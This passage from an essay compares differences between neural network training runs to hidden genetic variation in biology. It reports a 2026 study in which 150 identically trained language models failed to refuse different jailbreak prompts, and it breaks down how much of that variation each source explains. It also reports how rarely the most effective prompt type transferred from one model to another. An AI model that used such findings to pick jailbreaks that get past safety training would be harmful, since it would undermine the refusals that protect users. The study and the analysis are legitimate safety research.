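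The most informative measurement resembles a twin study and comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which examined prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it has learned to refuse. The researchers started with 75 models of a billion weights each, covering 25 versions of the pretraining data and three pretraining seeds per version. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. For each of 3,212 prompts, they recorded how often each model failed to refuse, then measured how closely pairs of models agreed across the prompts.

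| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These correlations can be used to roughly divide up the variance, as in human twin studies. If the influences simply add up, about 78 percent of the variation between prompts is common to all the models. Another 3 percent comes from the choice of pretraining data, 17 percent from the particular pretraining run and 2 percent from the order of examples in safety training. The choice of pretraining data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the differences between models.

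Models from repeated pretraining runs with the same seed were barely more alike than models from runs with different seeds. Tiny differences in how the hardware calculates can therefore have almost as much effect as a new seed. Developmental noise similarly makes genetically identical animals differ.

The 17 percent is good evidence that identical training procedures can produce different weaknesses, but weaker evidence for cryptic variation, because these correlations do not show whether the models behaved alike on ordinary prompts. The safety training also included other prompts of this kind, so the test conditions were unusual for the models but not entirely new to them. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 150 and 300 million weights, but all of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Cost makes larger tests difficult. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining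 Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports an effect that kept its direction across three seeds at 3 billion weights, but the main experiments at that size used about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat every experiment.

### How far the differences weaken the parallel

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, while gradient descent changes weights to reduce error. In the cow example, gradient descent preserves the initial difference between the two weights. Mutation and drift would keep changing it, so separate populations would grow further apart. Hidden differences can therefore exist in both populations and networks, but they have different origins. Fehlauer and colleagues found that these differences can also grow during training in large artificial neural networks.

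Selection and gradient descent both act weakly on rare cases. If one training photograph in 1,000 shows a cow on a beach and the step size is 0.1, the error on beach cows takes about 7,000 steps to halve, compared with one or two steps for cows on grass. Drift can overwhelm selection when exposure is this rare, but gradient descent in this example would eventually correct the error. Real training uses small random batches, which add noise, and stops after a limited number of steps, so a model may still fail to learn very rare cases. The parallel therefore largely holds, although it takes a different form because gradients, unlike mutations, are directed toward lower error.

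Regularization is a more serious difference because it acts on weights that the examples do not constrain. A penalty on large weights gradually removes the difference between w₁ and w₂, so every run ends with both weights near 0.5. This removes the hidden variation, but every run now gives a cow on a beach a score of about 0.5 instead of 1. Pleiotropy has a similar effect in organisms, since an allele that even slightly reduces fitness in ordinary conditions no longer drifts freely.

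Broad pretraining also reduces hidden differences, by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. Two BiT models disagreed on 25 percent of ObjectNet photographs, half as many as two ResNet-50 models did. But the BiT models shared one pretraining run, so the comparison left out any differences that arise in pretraining. In the 2026 twin-style study, pretraining accounted for much more of the variation than safety training did. Regularization and broad pretraining weaken the parallel but do not remove every difference between runs.

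The parallel is much weaker for adaptation. Developers usually release many copies of one trained model, so every copy has the same weakness and selection has no V_A to act on. Separately trained models also cannot readily exchange weights as parents combine alleles, because weights in the same position may have different functions. Developers can train several models and choose between them or average their outputs, but they must do this deliberately. Otherwise, differences between seeds make it uncertain which model a developer has and do not provide variation that helps the released model adapt.

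Developers can also test a model in unusual conditions before releasing it and retrain it if it fails, whereas natural selection cannot prepare a population for an environment it has never met. Testing therefore makes hidden differences less likely to cause failures after release, at least in the conditions tested. The results may not apply to the next model, though. Chang and colleagues compared models from different pretraining runs on the same data and found that the type of prompt that most often defeated one model was also the most effective against another in only 27 percent of comparisons.

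The largest objection is that many failures are the same in every run. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was only 2.4 points. Most of the variation in Chang's study was also common to all the models. Structural failures, such as reliance on ink marks, should recur whenever developers use the same training data. In biological terms, these shifts mainly change the mean. Hidden differences between runs therefore explain only part, and sometimes a small part, of how a model performs on unfamiliar inputs.

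### What biology can contribute

The theory of weak selection suggests that training runs should disagree most about inputs that are rare in the training data and depend on weights that common inputs barely constrain. Researchers could test this by adding an artificial rule to the data, at frequencies from one example in 100 to one in a million. They would train several models at each frequency and compare them on ordinary inputs and on inputs that require the rule. This experiment would be easier with models than with animals, because biologists can rarely control how often a population met a particular condition in the past.

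Researchers could test every model on both kinds of input, much as breeding studies split families between environments. Fine-tuning each pretrained model several times would show whether the differences arose in pretraining or fine-tuning. Researchers would need to report the change in average accuracy separately from the change in variation between runs, and to allow for models having more room to disagree on harder inputs.

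They would also need enough runs. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a run's score on ordinary inputs does not predict its score on unusual ones. The estimated variance would then have to rise about 39-fold for the increase to be significant with three runs, but only 1.8-fold with 50. Comparing answers to thousands of individual prompts reveals more about a few runs, but not how unusual those runs are.

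An artificial neural network's failure rate after release depends on how often people give it each kind of unusual input and how often it fails on each kind. Developers have to measure both for the model they intend to release. They cannot infer the failure rate from biology, since even among animals and plants, genetic variance rises in some novel environments and falls in others.
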